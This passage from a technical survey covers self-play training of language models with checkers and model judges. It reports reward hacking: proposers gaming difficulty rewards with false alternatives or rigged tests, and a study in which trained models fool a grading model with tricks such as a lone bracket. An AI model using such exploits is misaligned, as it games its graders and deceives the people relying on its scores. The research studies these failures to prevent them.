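These figures don't give an exact rate of bad specifications, because a failed comparison means only that Verus found no proof, and some of the references were probably wrong too. Of 61 references that Wang and colleagues picked out for review, 36 seemed to have defects.

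*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports a stricter test of a system that used Claude Opus 4.7 to write verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's samples, but only 1.9% had a proof tied to a function or condition defined in the specification. The test checks how the code is organised, so a program that fails it can still be correct.

Models seem much more prone to omitting a requirement than to writing a trivial specification, one that is always true. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a small Dafny model after reinforcement learning. In 60 cases the specification was weaker than the reference, in four it was trivial, and the other 51 could not be verified. Omissions are harder to catch, because a program can check for trivial specifications much more easily than for ones that omit something a person would have wanted.

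In PSV, the proposer writes the specification, so the solver can't loosen it, but the proposer can still write a vacuous one. Before the solver sees a new specification, Verus checks it with a dummy function body that it accepts without verifying. Only about 48% of the distinct proposals passed, which saved a lot of computing, but this step tests little more than whether the specification is well formed. A specification with contradictory preconditions would pass, the solver would succeed on all ten attempts, and the specification would enter the pool labeled "easy".

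This probably does little damage. The resulting program meets the specification, and since nobody had a particular program in mind, an odd specification is only a different exercise. AlphaProof's mistranslated theorems were similar and mainly wasted practice. Wilf and colleagues do not report how many of their specifications were empty, but their proposer received no reward for writing them. A proposer trained on a reward might learn to produce worthless problems.

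### Theorems made of alternatives

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a rewarded proposer long enough to observe its behavior. They worked in Lean, the proof checker that AlphaProof used, and began with 3,323 target theorems. Most were automatic translations of mathematics problems from school to undergraduate level. They had removed the easy ones and used several filters to remove false ones.

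In every round, the solver attempts each target eight times. For each target the solver has never proved, the proposer (which the paper calls the Conjecturer) writes one new theorem that should be easier and help with the target, and the solver attempts that eight times too. The solver and proposer both start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been trained extensively in Lean. The solver learns only from correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time.

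The proposer's basic reward is 1 minus the solve rate, as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, except that the easiest 30% of the new theorems in each batch also get no reward. The highest possible reward, 0.875, goes to a theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts.

With this reward alone, the proposer began writing theorems with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C" after about 4 million generated answers. These rose to more than 80% of its theorems, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver was proving more invented theorems than before but learning less from them about the targets.

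Statements of the form "A or B" might earn the proposer reward because they can have a low solve rate without containing any difficult mathematics. To prove one in Lean, the solver usually has to choose one side and prove it. If only one of several alternatives is provable, most attempts will pick a wrong one. The proposer can therefore make a theorem harder by adding false alternatives.

Lean accepted only valid proofs, and the solve rate accurately measured how hard each theorem was for the solver. The reward failed because it treated all difficulty as equally useful.

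### A guide with a rubric

Bailey and colleagues' solution, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third copy of the model, called the Guide. It reads each invented theorem alongside its target and scores it in three ways:

- relevance to the target, from 0 to 5
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 for a single clear statement to 4 for a tangle of unrelated alternatives
- whether the theorem has unnecessary assumptions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

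A theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets a total of zero. For the rest, the total is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), which can reach 8. The team multiplies this total by the basic reward to get the proposer's reward, then rescales the rewards within each batch.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, for a basic reward of 0.75. If the Guide gives it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, and finds no unnecessary assumptions, its total is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the final reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A string of unrelated alternatives that the solver proves once in eight attempts has a higher basic reward, 0.875, but the Guide scores it zero, so its final reward is also zero.

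With the Guide, the invented theorems stayed about as long as the targets and contained about as many alternatives. For one unsolved target about a triangle, the proposer wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, a case the full proof would need. Without the Guide, it wrote a convoluted statement full of alternatives for the same target.

After about 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated answers, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost a hundred times larger, did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had by then generated roughly 1,900 answers per target, including answers to invented theorems. The result is still notable because the same model trained only on the targets levelled off lower. Bailey and colleagues estimate that Self-Guided Self-Play would eventually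 solve about 7% more targets than training on the targets alone. Self-play proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that training on the targets alone never solved.

The Guide contributed only part of this gain. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that, with unlimited training, the system would solve 67.1% of targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Removing some of the data shifted such estimates by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainty, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

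Giving the proposer a target for each new theorem apparently mattered more. When the proposer wrote theorems on any topic, with neither a target nor the Guide, the solver did no better than with no invented theorems. Keeping the proposer fixed also worked less well than training it without the Guide, because the solver soon mastered everything the fixed proposer wrote. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to write the problem variants it trained on.

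The proposer also needs a solver whose results vary across attempts at the same problem. With CISPO, a common training method, the solver's answers to any one problem became nearly identical, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer then earned almost no reward and stopped learning, and the final result was no better than training on the targets alone.

As the solver got closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the theorems the proposer wrote for that target. Bailey and colleagues see this as a sign that the theorems helped. The same pattern could appear even if the theorems didn't help, since a solver that is close to proving a theorem will probably find related theorems easier.

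### Where the taste came from

Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions by trial and error. They started a long test run, looked for flaws in the theorems it produced, and changed the instructions so that the Guide would mark down theorems that had them. They say the details of the instructions greatly affect what the proposer writes. The final rubric heavily penalizes strings of alternatives, which were the proposer's most obvious failure.

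The final system's low share of either-or theorems is therefore weak evidence that a language model can recognise a good problem unaided, because the instructions describe bad problems in detail. The number of targets proved is better evidence, because Lean checks the proofs and the rubric doesn't mention this number.

People's judgment about which mathematics is worth doing re-entered the loop through the rubric and the list of 3,323 theorems, most of which began as problems written for students and competitions. The list was probably more important, given the results without targets. AlphaGo Zero needed no equivalent because its designers made that choice once, when they picked Go.

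Still, the Guide has less power than a learned judge that grades answers. It can't make Lean accept a false proof, so its mistakes waste practice time and can't teach the solver that a wrong proof is right. However, the proposer could learn to get high scores from it by writing theorems that look relevant and tidy but don't help with the target. The Guide's average score stayed high throughout the run, as would be expected whether or not this was happening.

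The Guide also wasn't trained during the run, so a new kind of worthless theorem that the rubric doesn't cover could earn full marks until someone noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets will need a Guide that can learn what makes a problem useful. They suggest training it to give high scores to invented theorems that soon led to a proof of their target. Lean's proof checks would then help determine which problems were worth setting, although people would still choose the targets.

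## What happens when the checker is removed or replaced by a model

Zhao and colleagues used a Python interpreter to decide which tasks entered the Absolute Zero Reasoner's training and to score its answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) turned off each job separately to see which one keeps the self-play loop working.

### Admitting tasks and scoring answers

Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, was trained to predict what a Python function prints for a given input. The same model also proposed the functions. The data gate let a task into training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every proposal that the system could parse went in.

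The solver's answers could be scored by how well they agree with each other instead of against the interpreter's output. The model answers each question 16 times, and each answer's score is the share of the 16 that match it. If ten answers are 7 and six are 9, every 7 scores 0.625 and every 9 scores 0.375, regardless of which is correct.

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. That rate was also measured in two ways, against the interpreter's output or against the output the proposer had supplied. The table gives accuracy after training in seven configurations. The last column is for a tiny artificial language, described below.

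| Gate | Solver scored by | Proposer's reward relies on | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Interpreter | Its own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.38 |
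| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, scoring by agreement lowered the score by only four points when the gate was in place. Without the gate, every run ended below 0.01, including the two that scored the solver's answers against the interpreter. Tests of two other skills, finding an input and writing code, followed the same pattern.

Agreement works even for a model that starts out right 14% of the time, probably because a well-behaved program has only one correct output. Wrong answers tend to differ from each other, so the most common answer is often right even when most answers are wrong.

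### Two ways to collapse

Without the gate, a model scored by agreement can earn full marks by giving the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. In the Python runs this took about 200 steps, after which the 16 answers agreed almost perfectly and almost all were wrong. Every answer then earned the same reward, so the model stopped changing.

Under agreement scoring, bad tasks earned more reward than good ones because the model agreed with itself most easily on ambiguous tasks.

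The runs scored by the interpreter failed for a different reason. The proposer began writing programs whose output depends on the order in which Python stores a set, on how it displays decimals, or on side effects. Such tasks have no single right answer, which explains why the model learned nothing useful. This is a weaker explanation for the fall in accuracy from 0.14 to almost zero, so training on these tasks probably also rewarded some habit that fails on ordinary programs.

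The tiny language helps separate the two failures. It has two whole-number variables and 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. An expression either fails or always returns the same integer, so no task can be ambiguous. Without the gate, runs scored by the interpreter stayed near their starting level, and only runs scored by agreement collapsed. Collapse by agreement therefore doesn't depend on quirks of Python.

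Each figure for the tiny language comes from 150 test problems, so its standard error is about four points. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are much larger than that, but the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it is smaller. These runs therefore give little evidence about whether the gate helps a model learn when ambiguity is impossible.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Of the two Python runs with agreement scoring and no gate, the one whose proposer was rewarded using the interpreter collapsed sooner. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver reaches a false consensus faster. The evidence is thin, because both Python runs ended near zero, and in the tiny language the run with the interpreter-based proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

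### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failed tasks through, in runs where neither reward used the interpreter. Accuracy late in training was 0.674 when they let none through, 0.668 at 5%, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%.

The 5% run looks harmless on the test scores, but on the training tasks the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy had grown from 0.16 to 0.44. A broader average that included other kinds of problems showed no damage even at a 40% leak, where it was 0.329, slightly above its starting level of 0.313.

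Self-play seems to tolerate verifier errors less well than training on a fixed set of problems does. For fixed problems, theory predicts that learning continues as long as 1 − p − q, the share of the signal that survives the verifier's errors, is above zero. This share would be 0.6 for a gate that admits all good tasks and 40% of bad ones, yet the model trained with such a gate collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to feedback, since bad tasks in the training pool also change what the proposer writes next.

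In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and leaked 5% afterwards. By step 500 the run's accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked 5% from the start and lost almost no accuracy. Chance differences between runs may be large, in which case the collapse at a 40% leak is still reliable but the effect of a 5% leak is uncertain.

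Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because there were too few tasks at the right difficulty for the solver.

### Is a gate enough?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability whatever the reward. Their experiments support this for one small model and two tasks, both with short outputs that can be compared exactly. The gate is also a rule-based verifier, so the experiments still relied on the interpreter.

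The conclusion probably doesn't extend to longer answers. Two correct programs seldom look alike, so a vote among samples can't replace a check, and PSV-Verus did much worse when its solver trained on unverified programs. A gate also lets through tasks that are valid but worthless, such as the chains of alternatives that a rewarded proposer wrote in Lean. Mathematics problems in ordinary English have no interpreter to serve as a gate.

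### R-Zero: the majority answer as the answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play with no outside checker. It alternately trains two copies of one pretrained model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them.

In the Challenger's turn, the Solver answers each new question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and the share of answers that match it, p̂, stands in for accuracy. The Challenger's reward is

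1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions whose wording overlaps with others in the same batch. A question that splits the Solver five against five earns the full reward of 1. One on which eight answers agree earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing.

The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the Solver trains on them, earning a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The grounding objection to iterated amplification applies even more strongly here, because no person answers even the easiest questions.

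The filter discards questions on which at least eight of the ten answers agree, although their labels are the most likely to be right. Some of the labels it keeps have only three votes out of ten.

The method still worked for a while, raising the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds. Absolute Zero's method reached 46.4 with the same model. With questions from an untrained Challenger, the score rose only to 45.0, so training the Challenger accounted for well over half the gain. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, training the proposer added much less.

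The labels got worse as the questions got harder. According to VentureBeat, 79% were correct in the first round, and the share fell after that. The models' scores eventually fell too. The 4-billion-parameter model dropped to 46.5 in the fourth round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after a single round. Huang and colleagues found that the decline began later in larger models but still occurred.

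Two other teams ran the same loop for longer. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics tests. The teams ran the tests differently, so their starting scores differ and comparisons are useful mainly within a row.

| Who ran R-Zero | Before training | Peak, round 3 | Last round run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developers | 42.6 | 49.1 | 46.5 (round 4) |
| R-Diverse team | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 (round 5) |
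| R-Quest team | 46.2 | 49.1 | 34.6 (round 10) |

### Questions without answers, and the same question again

In *Questioning the Questions*, the R-Quest team (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took 200 of the Challenger's questions from each of five rounds and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was well posed. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The invalid questions had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions.

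The agreement filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. An invalid question has no correct answer, so by this estimate at most 27.6% of the labels could have been right. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove badly posed questions because they thought these produce very low agreement. But many evidently produce middling agreement, which both the filter and the Challenger's reward favor. Removing the filter still lowered scores in their three-round tests.

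To test whether invalid questions cause the decline, Li, Huang and colleagues trained two copies of the model on 1,273 questions each. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid questions, which one set kept as the Challenger had written them. In the other set, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The copy trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, while the copy trained on the unrepaired set scored 46.5, barely above the model's starting score of 46.2. The invalid questions therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the valid ones, at least in a single round of training.

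The questions also became repetitive. In a sample of 200 from the fifth round, three types of problem accounted for 59.5%. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it measures repetition by overlap in wording. A question about chickens and rabbits shares few words with the same question about cars and bicycles. The penalty treated the most common type as 22 separate groups, so each group looked small.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) also found repetition across rounds. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to one of its three nearest predecessors. The share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% while R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell, because the Challenger had learned to vary the wording rather than the mathematics.

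### Where the remedies get their judgment

Each proposed remedy puts back some outside source of judgment about questions.

*R-Diverse* has a ready-made coding model translate every question into a short Python program with generic variable names. A second ready-made model turns the program into a list of numbers, so the system can compare solution methods instead of wording. The Challenger loses reward for questions close to any earlier one, including those from past rounds. After five rounds the model scored 52.6, while R-Zero's score had fallen to 42.9. Without the memory of earlier questions, R-Diverse scored 49.6.

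Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, gives the question-writer a map. The method, Prism, sorts about 12,500 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, into 128 regions and counts how often new questions land in each. A question's reward is its difficulty score multiplied by

1 + 5·exp(−n/n̄)

where n is the recent count for its region and n̄ the average count. An unvisited region multiplies the reward by 6 and an averagely visited one by about 2.8. Prism scored highest on six of seven tests against five rival methods. Mishra acknowledges that it isn't fully data-free, since people wrote the problems behind the map.

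R-Quest checks questions for validity as well as novelty. Before self-play begins, the Solver trains on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has marked as valid or invalid. It learns to reply INVALID to flawed questions and is penalized for rejecting sound ones. During self-play, a question counts as invalid if more than half of nine replies are INVALID, and the question-writer loses reward for it. An untrained copy of the model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and a single match in type cancels the reward. A question passes this comparison about 43% of the time if 10% of the batch is of the same type, but only 6% of the time if 30% is.

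After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the starting model, while R-Zero scored 11.57 below it. The preliminary training alone had added only 0.9 points, so most of the gain came from self-play with a better filter. R-Quest in effect rebuilds the data gate as a learned judge whose standard comes from a far stronger commercial model.

People can also supply the judgment directly. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. Mishra objects that this pulls the questions towards the topics in those examples.

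### Questions from documents

These repairs make better use of what a model already contains. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that this has a limit, because when one model writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers, all three steps transform the same information in its weights. Self-play can still help, since working out an answer can turn something implicit in the weights into a usable skill. But a closed loop adds no new facts, so they want systems to bring in outside material as they improve.

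AlphaGo Zero did not need such material because the rules of Go determined the result of each game, whereas a majority vote only returns the model's most common answer.

*SPICE* (2025) takes that outside material from a large collection of web documents. A Challenger writes questions from passages in the documents, and a Reasoner answers them. In Huang and colleagues' loop, both sides have the same knowledge, so a shared false belief can pass as a correct answer. In SPICE, the Challenger can use information that may not be in the model's weights, and the answer key comes from the document. SPICE outperformed self-play without documents on both mathematical and general reasoning tests.

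Documents are a less reliable check on answers than an interpreter, because the text may be wrong and a model still has to extract the answer correctly. Human writing largely replaces the rules here, so the answers still depend on people even though no person grades them.

### A judge that learns alongside the players

A request for a resignation letter or a travel plan has no single correct answer that a majority vote could identify. Chu, Jeon and colleagues designed *J-Zero* for tasks like these. A Challenger writes requests, a Solver responds, and a Judge scores each response between 0 and 1. The Solver tries to raise the score and the Challenger tries to lower it, subject to penalties for repetition and bad formatting. The Solver trains on the requests where its scores vary most.

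A fixed judge stops being useful once it can no longer tell the Solver's good responses from its better ones, so J-Zero trains the Judge too. Using the Judge's own scores for this would only reinforce its biases. The system instead assumes which of two responses is better from how they came about:

- The Solver's response should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver practises answering.
- A response assembled from parts should beat one written in a single go. The Challenger splits the request into three to five subtasks, the Solver does each, and the Challenger combines the results.

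The second assumption comes from iterated amplification. For each pair, training reduces −log σ(J⁺ − J⁻), where J⁺ and J⁻ are the Judge's raw scores for the supposedly better and worse responses and σ converts the difference into a probability. This loss is small when the Judge already ranks the pair in the assumed order.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses. Claude preferred the Solver's response to the Challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. The assembled response won only 21.1% of its comparisons in the first round and didn't win a majority until the fourth, but later won 70 to 80%. Since the Judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, only about 55% of its first-round labels agreed with Claude, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Amplification seems to help only once the model can do the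 individual parts well.

The results are good all the same. The starting model was again Qwen3-4B-Base, and each figure averages several tests.

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

In these tests, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked in the second. When J-Zero started from Llama 3.2 3B instead, its open-ended score rose only from 17.0 to 17.3, so the large gains may depend on the starting model. Other language models graded the open-ended tests, and their preferences may overlap with the Judge's.

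More than half of the gain on open-ended tasks came with a fixed Judge. That Judge began as a reward model from the series in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs built with human supervision for quality and human-guided language models for scale. Human judgment therefore returns through the Judge's starting weights, and the loop then adjusts that judgment without further human input.

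There is some evidence that the adjustment was sound. On RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, the Judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain was larger, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs where the worse response has the more polished style.

### How models exploit a model judge

A learned judge can also accept nonsense. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models that judge whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference. Some accept a lone opening bracket, or just the words "Thought process:". One judge accepted the bracket on 63% of problems.

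A model with 1.5 billion parameters was first trained briefly on examples that planted 14 tricks for fooling a judge. It was then trained on mathematics problems with the judge's verdict as its only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. The tricks took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones.

For each trick, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. If the model uses a trick in 3% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, then with 256 answers per training step, about 4.6 earn an undeserved reward. In all 12 runs, the trick with the highest product was the first to take hold.

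The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model could trick it. Of two related judges, the model tricked the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept the model's tricks much more often.

Training reinforces cheating more strongly on hard problems because the update compares answers within a group. If a group of eight contains no genuinely correct answer, one accepted trick is the only answer with a reward, and the update pushes the model strongly towards it. On easy problems, several correct answers are also rewarded, so the push towards the trick is weaker. In self-play, a Challenger rewarded for difficulty will therefore steer training towards the problems where cheating is reinforced most.

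These experiments give better evidence of which flaw a model will exploit than of how often models discover one. When the tricks weren't planted, only 19 of 174,760 answers used any of them, and no exploit became established within 300 steps. In another team's earlier runs, though, a model ended up exploiting one of the same judges, so the problem can also arise without planted tricks.

J-Zero keeps training its Judge, which might close such loopholes, but the training labels depend on which model wrote a response, not on its content. If the Solver learned a trick that didn't improve its responses, the pairs that favor the Solver over the Challenger would train the Judge to reward the trick. The responses assembled from subtask answers might correct this, provided the Solver didn't use the trick on the subtasks too. *J-Zero* reports no such failure, and the Judge's improvement on RM-Bench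 is evidence against one.

### Giving an open-ended task a checkable result

Another approach is to build a game around the open-ended task so that a rule can decide part of it. 机器之心's *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes SpyRL, which resembles a party game about finding the impostor. Several copies of a model summarise the same report, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with passages blanked out. The players then read all the summaries and vote on who the spy is.

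The program that sets up the game records the spy's identity, so it can score every vote exactly. Writers lose reward for each vote against them, which pushes them to write summaries with no apparent gaps. As the voters improve, they notice subtler gaps, and the writers have to become more thorough.

The overlap between Qwen3-4B's summaries of a set of government reports and the reference summaries rose from 30.2 to 36.7. Ten doctoral students compared 400 samples of creative writing without knowing which system had written them. On one set of prompts, they preferred SpyRL's writing to the original model's 80% of the time, to R-Zero's 78.5% of the time and to Absolute Zero's 74% of the time.

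The rule determines only who the spy was. The writers' reward still depends on votes cast by models, so the game still uses a learned judge, but that judge trains on a question with a definite answer. It needs no human ratings, although people wrote the source texts and designed the game. A spy who invents plausible details to cover a gap could escape suspicion, since the players have no rule for checking whether a summary is faithful.

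## Self-play in software projects and simulated apps

Each of the Absolute Zero Reasoner's Python puzzles has a single short answer. Repairing a real software project takes many steps, since a programmer has to find the faulty code, change it, run the project's tests and often try again. A program can still check the result, because most projects come with tests. A program can also check tasks in a simulated household or phone, because the simulator can record the exact final state. Two recent systems use such checks to let language models set themselves much longer tasks.

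### Planting a bug and repairing it

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe a method from Meta in which one model damages software and then repairs it. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.) The model starts with a working copy of a real project, and nobody tells it how to run the project's tests. A round goes like this:

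1. As proposer, the model explores the project, picks a set of tests that pass, and writes a script to run them.
2. It removes or changes code so that some of those tests fail but the project still runs.
3. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that expose the damage.
4. As solver, the same model receives the damaged project. Its instructions show the tests that the proposer removed and ask it to make the code pass them.
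5. A program restores the original test files and runs them on the repaired project. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

Restoring the test files stops the solver from earning the reward by editing the tests. The system also deletes the project's version history before the solver starts, because the history contains the original code.

A program checks the proposer's bug by running the code. The tests must pass before the damage, enough of them must fail after it, and weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. The program also restores the damaged files one at a time, and rejects the bug unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This stops the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant changes, but it also rejects any bug that the solver could fix only by repairing two files together, and some of those might be good practice.

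When a repair fails, the system can turn the half-repaired project into a new problem, which Wei and colleagues call a "higher-order bug". These bugs look more like programmers' real mistakes than a missing block of code does.

The proposer earns −1 for a bug that fails the checks and −0.8 for one that the solver repairs in all or none of its eight attempts. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solve rate, so a bug that the solver repairs twice in eight attempts earns 0.55. For valid bugs, the expected reward is 1.8 times the Absolute Zero Reasoner's, minus 0.8, so both peak at a solve rate of about 26%.

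### Gains on real bug reports

Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a 32-billion-parameter Meta coding model for 150 steps on 512 graphics processors. Its success rate rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues checked by people, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training.

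The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, but the self-play model had practised only on bugs defined by tests, so its gain can't come from practice at reading bug reports. The evaluation noise on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, much smaller than the gain over the starting model.

The kind of bug somewhat affected how much the solver learned. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the proposer mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. Telling the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing such removals with bugs made by undoing past changes to the project worked best.

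A proposer rewarded for difficulty did only slightly better than one that earned 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because eight attempts give a noisy estimate of the solve rate, and a single number gives the proposer little information about what made a bug hard. Training the proposer also added little in the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

Training the model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs worked less well than the full loop. In the full loop, the bugs change as the model changes, even without a reward for difficulty, and the model may also learn about software by working out how to break it.

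### What the projects already contained

The method needs no human-written issue descriptions or test commands, and in that sense it uses much less human data than ordinary training. But people wrote the projects, which contain a lot of human judgment.

The most important part is the tests, which determine whether the solver has restored a function that the proposer broke. Programmers usually write a test because some behaviour matters and could break, so the tests record what they wanted the code to do. AlphaGo Zero's designers supplied one set of rules for every game, whereas each software project has its own tests.

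One of the proposer's prompts instructs it to search the version history for words such as "fix" and "crash" and undo the matching changes. This produces realistic bugs, because developers once encountered them and thought them worth fixing.

Wei and colleagues present this human material as an advantage. They argue that a person who interacted only with a Python interpreter, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner does, could learn everything about Python but not the knowledge in real software that doesn't follow from Python's rules.

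The tests are also the method's weak point because faulty repairs can pass them, as with any finite set of tests. The solver has access to the tests it must pass, so it could write code that satisfies only those cases. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest hiding some of the tests in future.

They also tried having the model describe its bugs in ordinary English. The descriptions copied the tests, contradicted themselves or were all alike, and they were hard to score automatically.

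### How a proposer could win without teaching anything

In Go, a player can win only by playing better than its opponent, but a proposer that is rewarded most at a particular solve rate could reach that rate without setting useful problems. Wei and colleagues discuss several ways a proposer could do so.

The simplest trick is a test that passes at random 26% of the time. Requiring tests to give the same result twice doesn't solve the problem, because the test could seed its random numbers with the solver's code. Any one repair would then always get the same result, but different repairs would pass or fail as if by chance. The system blocks this trick by restoring the project's own test files. A proposer could still hide a random failure in the code itself and scramble the rest so thoroughly that no solver could find it.

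A proposer could also stick to one kind of problem and adjust its length. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves, so the solver never practises anything else.

These strategies are theoretical, and a proposer might never discover the more elaborate ones. Wei and colleagues still advise against training for long enough to find out. They recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and basing its problems on varied real projects. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, got stronger the longer it played. Wei and colleagues couldn't have continued their own runs much further anyway, because the model became unstable and produced gibberish.

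### Acting first, then writing the instruction

Many tasks have no test suite. In a simulated kitchen, a proposer that writes a task at the start has no information about whether the fridge works or where the plates are, so the task may be impossible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the proposer do the task before describing it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' agent Alice also set tasks by doing them, but Explorer-Zero's proposer adds a written instruction and can mark its progress along the way.

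The household simulator, ALFWorld, works entirely in text. In one example from late in training, the proposer opens a cabinet, finds a plate, takes it to the fridge and cools it. It then gives a command that marks "Cool a plate" as a completed subtask, and the system records the state of the world. The proposer returns the plate to the cabinet and finishes with the instruction "Cool a plate and put it in a cabinet," and the system records the state again.

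A program then checks that the proposal includes a final instruction, repeats no subtasks, and mentions only objects that the proposer encountered. The simulator returns to its starting state, and the solver receives only the instruction.

To score an attempt, the program compares the changes in the solver's world with those in the proposer's. It treats identical objects as interchangeable, so the solver can use any of several identical plates. The solver scores 1 if the final states match. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of checkpoints (the states recorded at each subtask) that it reached at any point.

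| Solver's attempt | Checkpoint | Final state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cools a plate and puts it in a cabinet | Reached | Matches | 1 |
| Takes out a plate but never cools it | Missed | Doesn't match | 0 |
| Cools a plate and stops | Reached | Doesn't match | 1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. The task has only one checkpoint, so a solver that reaches it gets full marks and has no incentive to put the plate away. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a failed attempt which reaches every checkpoint scores as high as a successful one. Dividing by the number of checkpoints plus one would remove the tie.

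### Why partial credit matters

With a reward of 1 or 0, the usual training update learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If the solver succeeds with probability p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, about 66% of groups are wasted. Explorer-Zero trains its solver on groups of 16, which lowers the figure to 44%. Harder tasks need much larger groups. At p = 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64 are wasted, and getting below 5% would take 299 attempts per task.

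Partial credit lets the solver learn from failed attempts. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and 70% of failed attempts reach neither while 30% reach one. The chance that 16 failed attempts all earn the same reward is 0.7¹⁶ + 0.3¹⁶, or about 0.3%. The solver can therefore learn from nearly every group of 16, even when every attempt fails.

In the AppWorld experiments, which use simulated apps such as Spotify and Amazon, about 22% of attempts earned no reward by the end with checkpoints, compared with about 39% without them. The checkpoints helped most on tasks that needed many steps and little on simple ones.

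### Aiming for half

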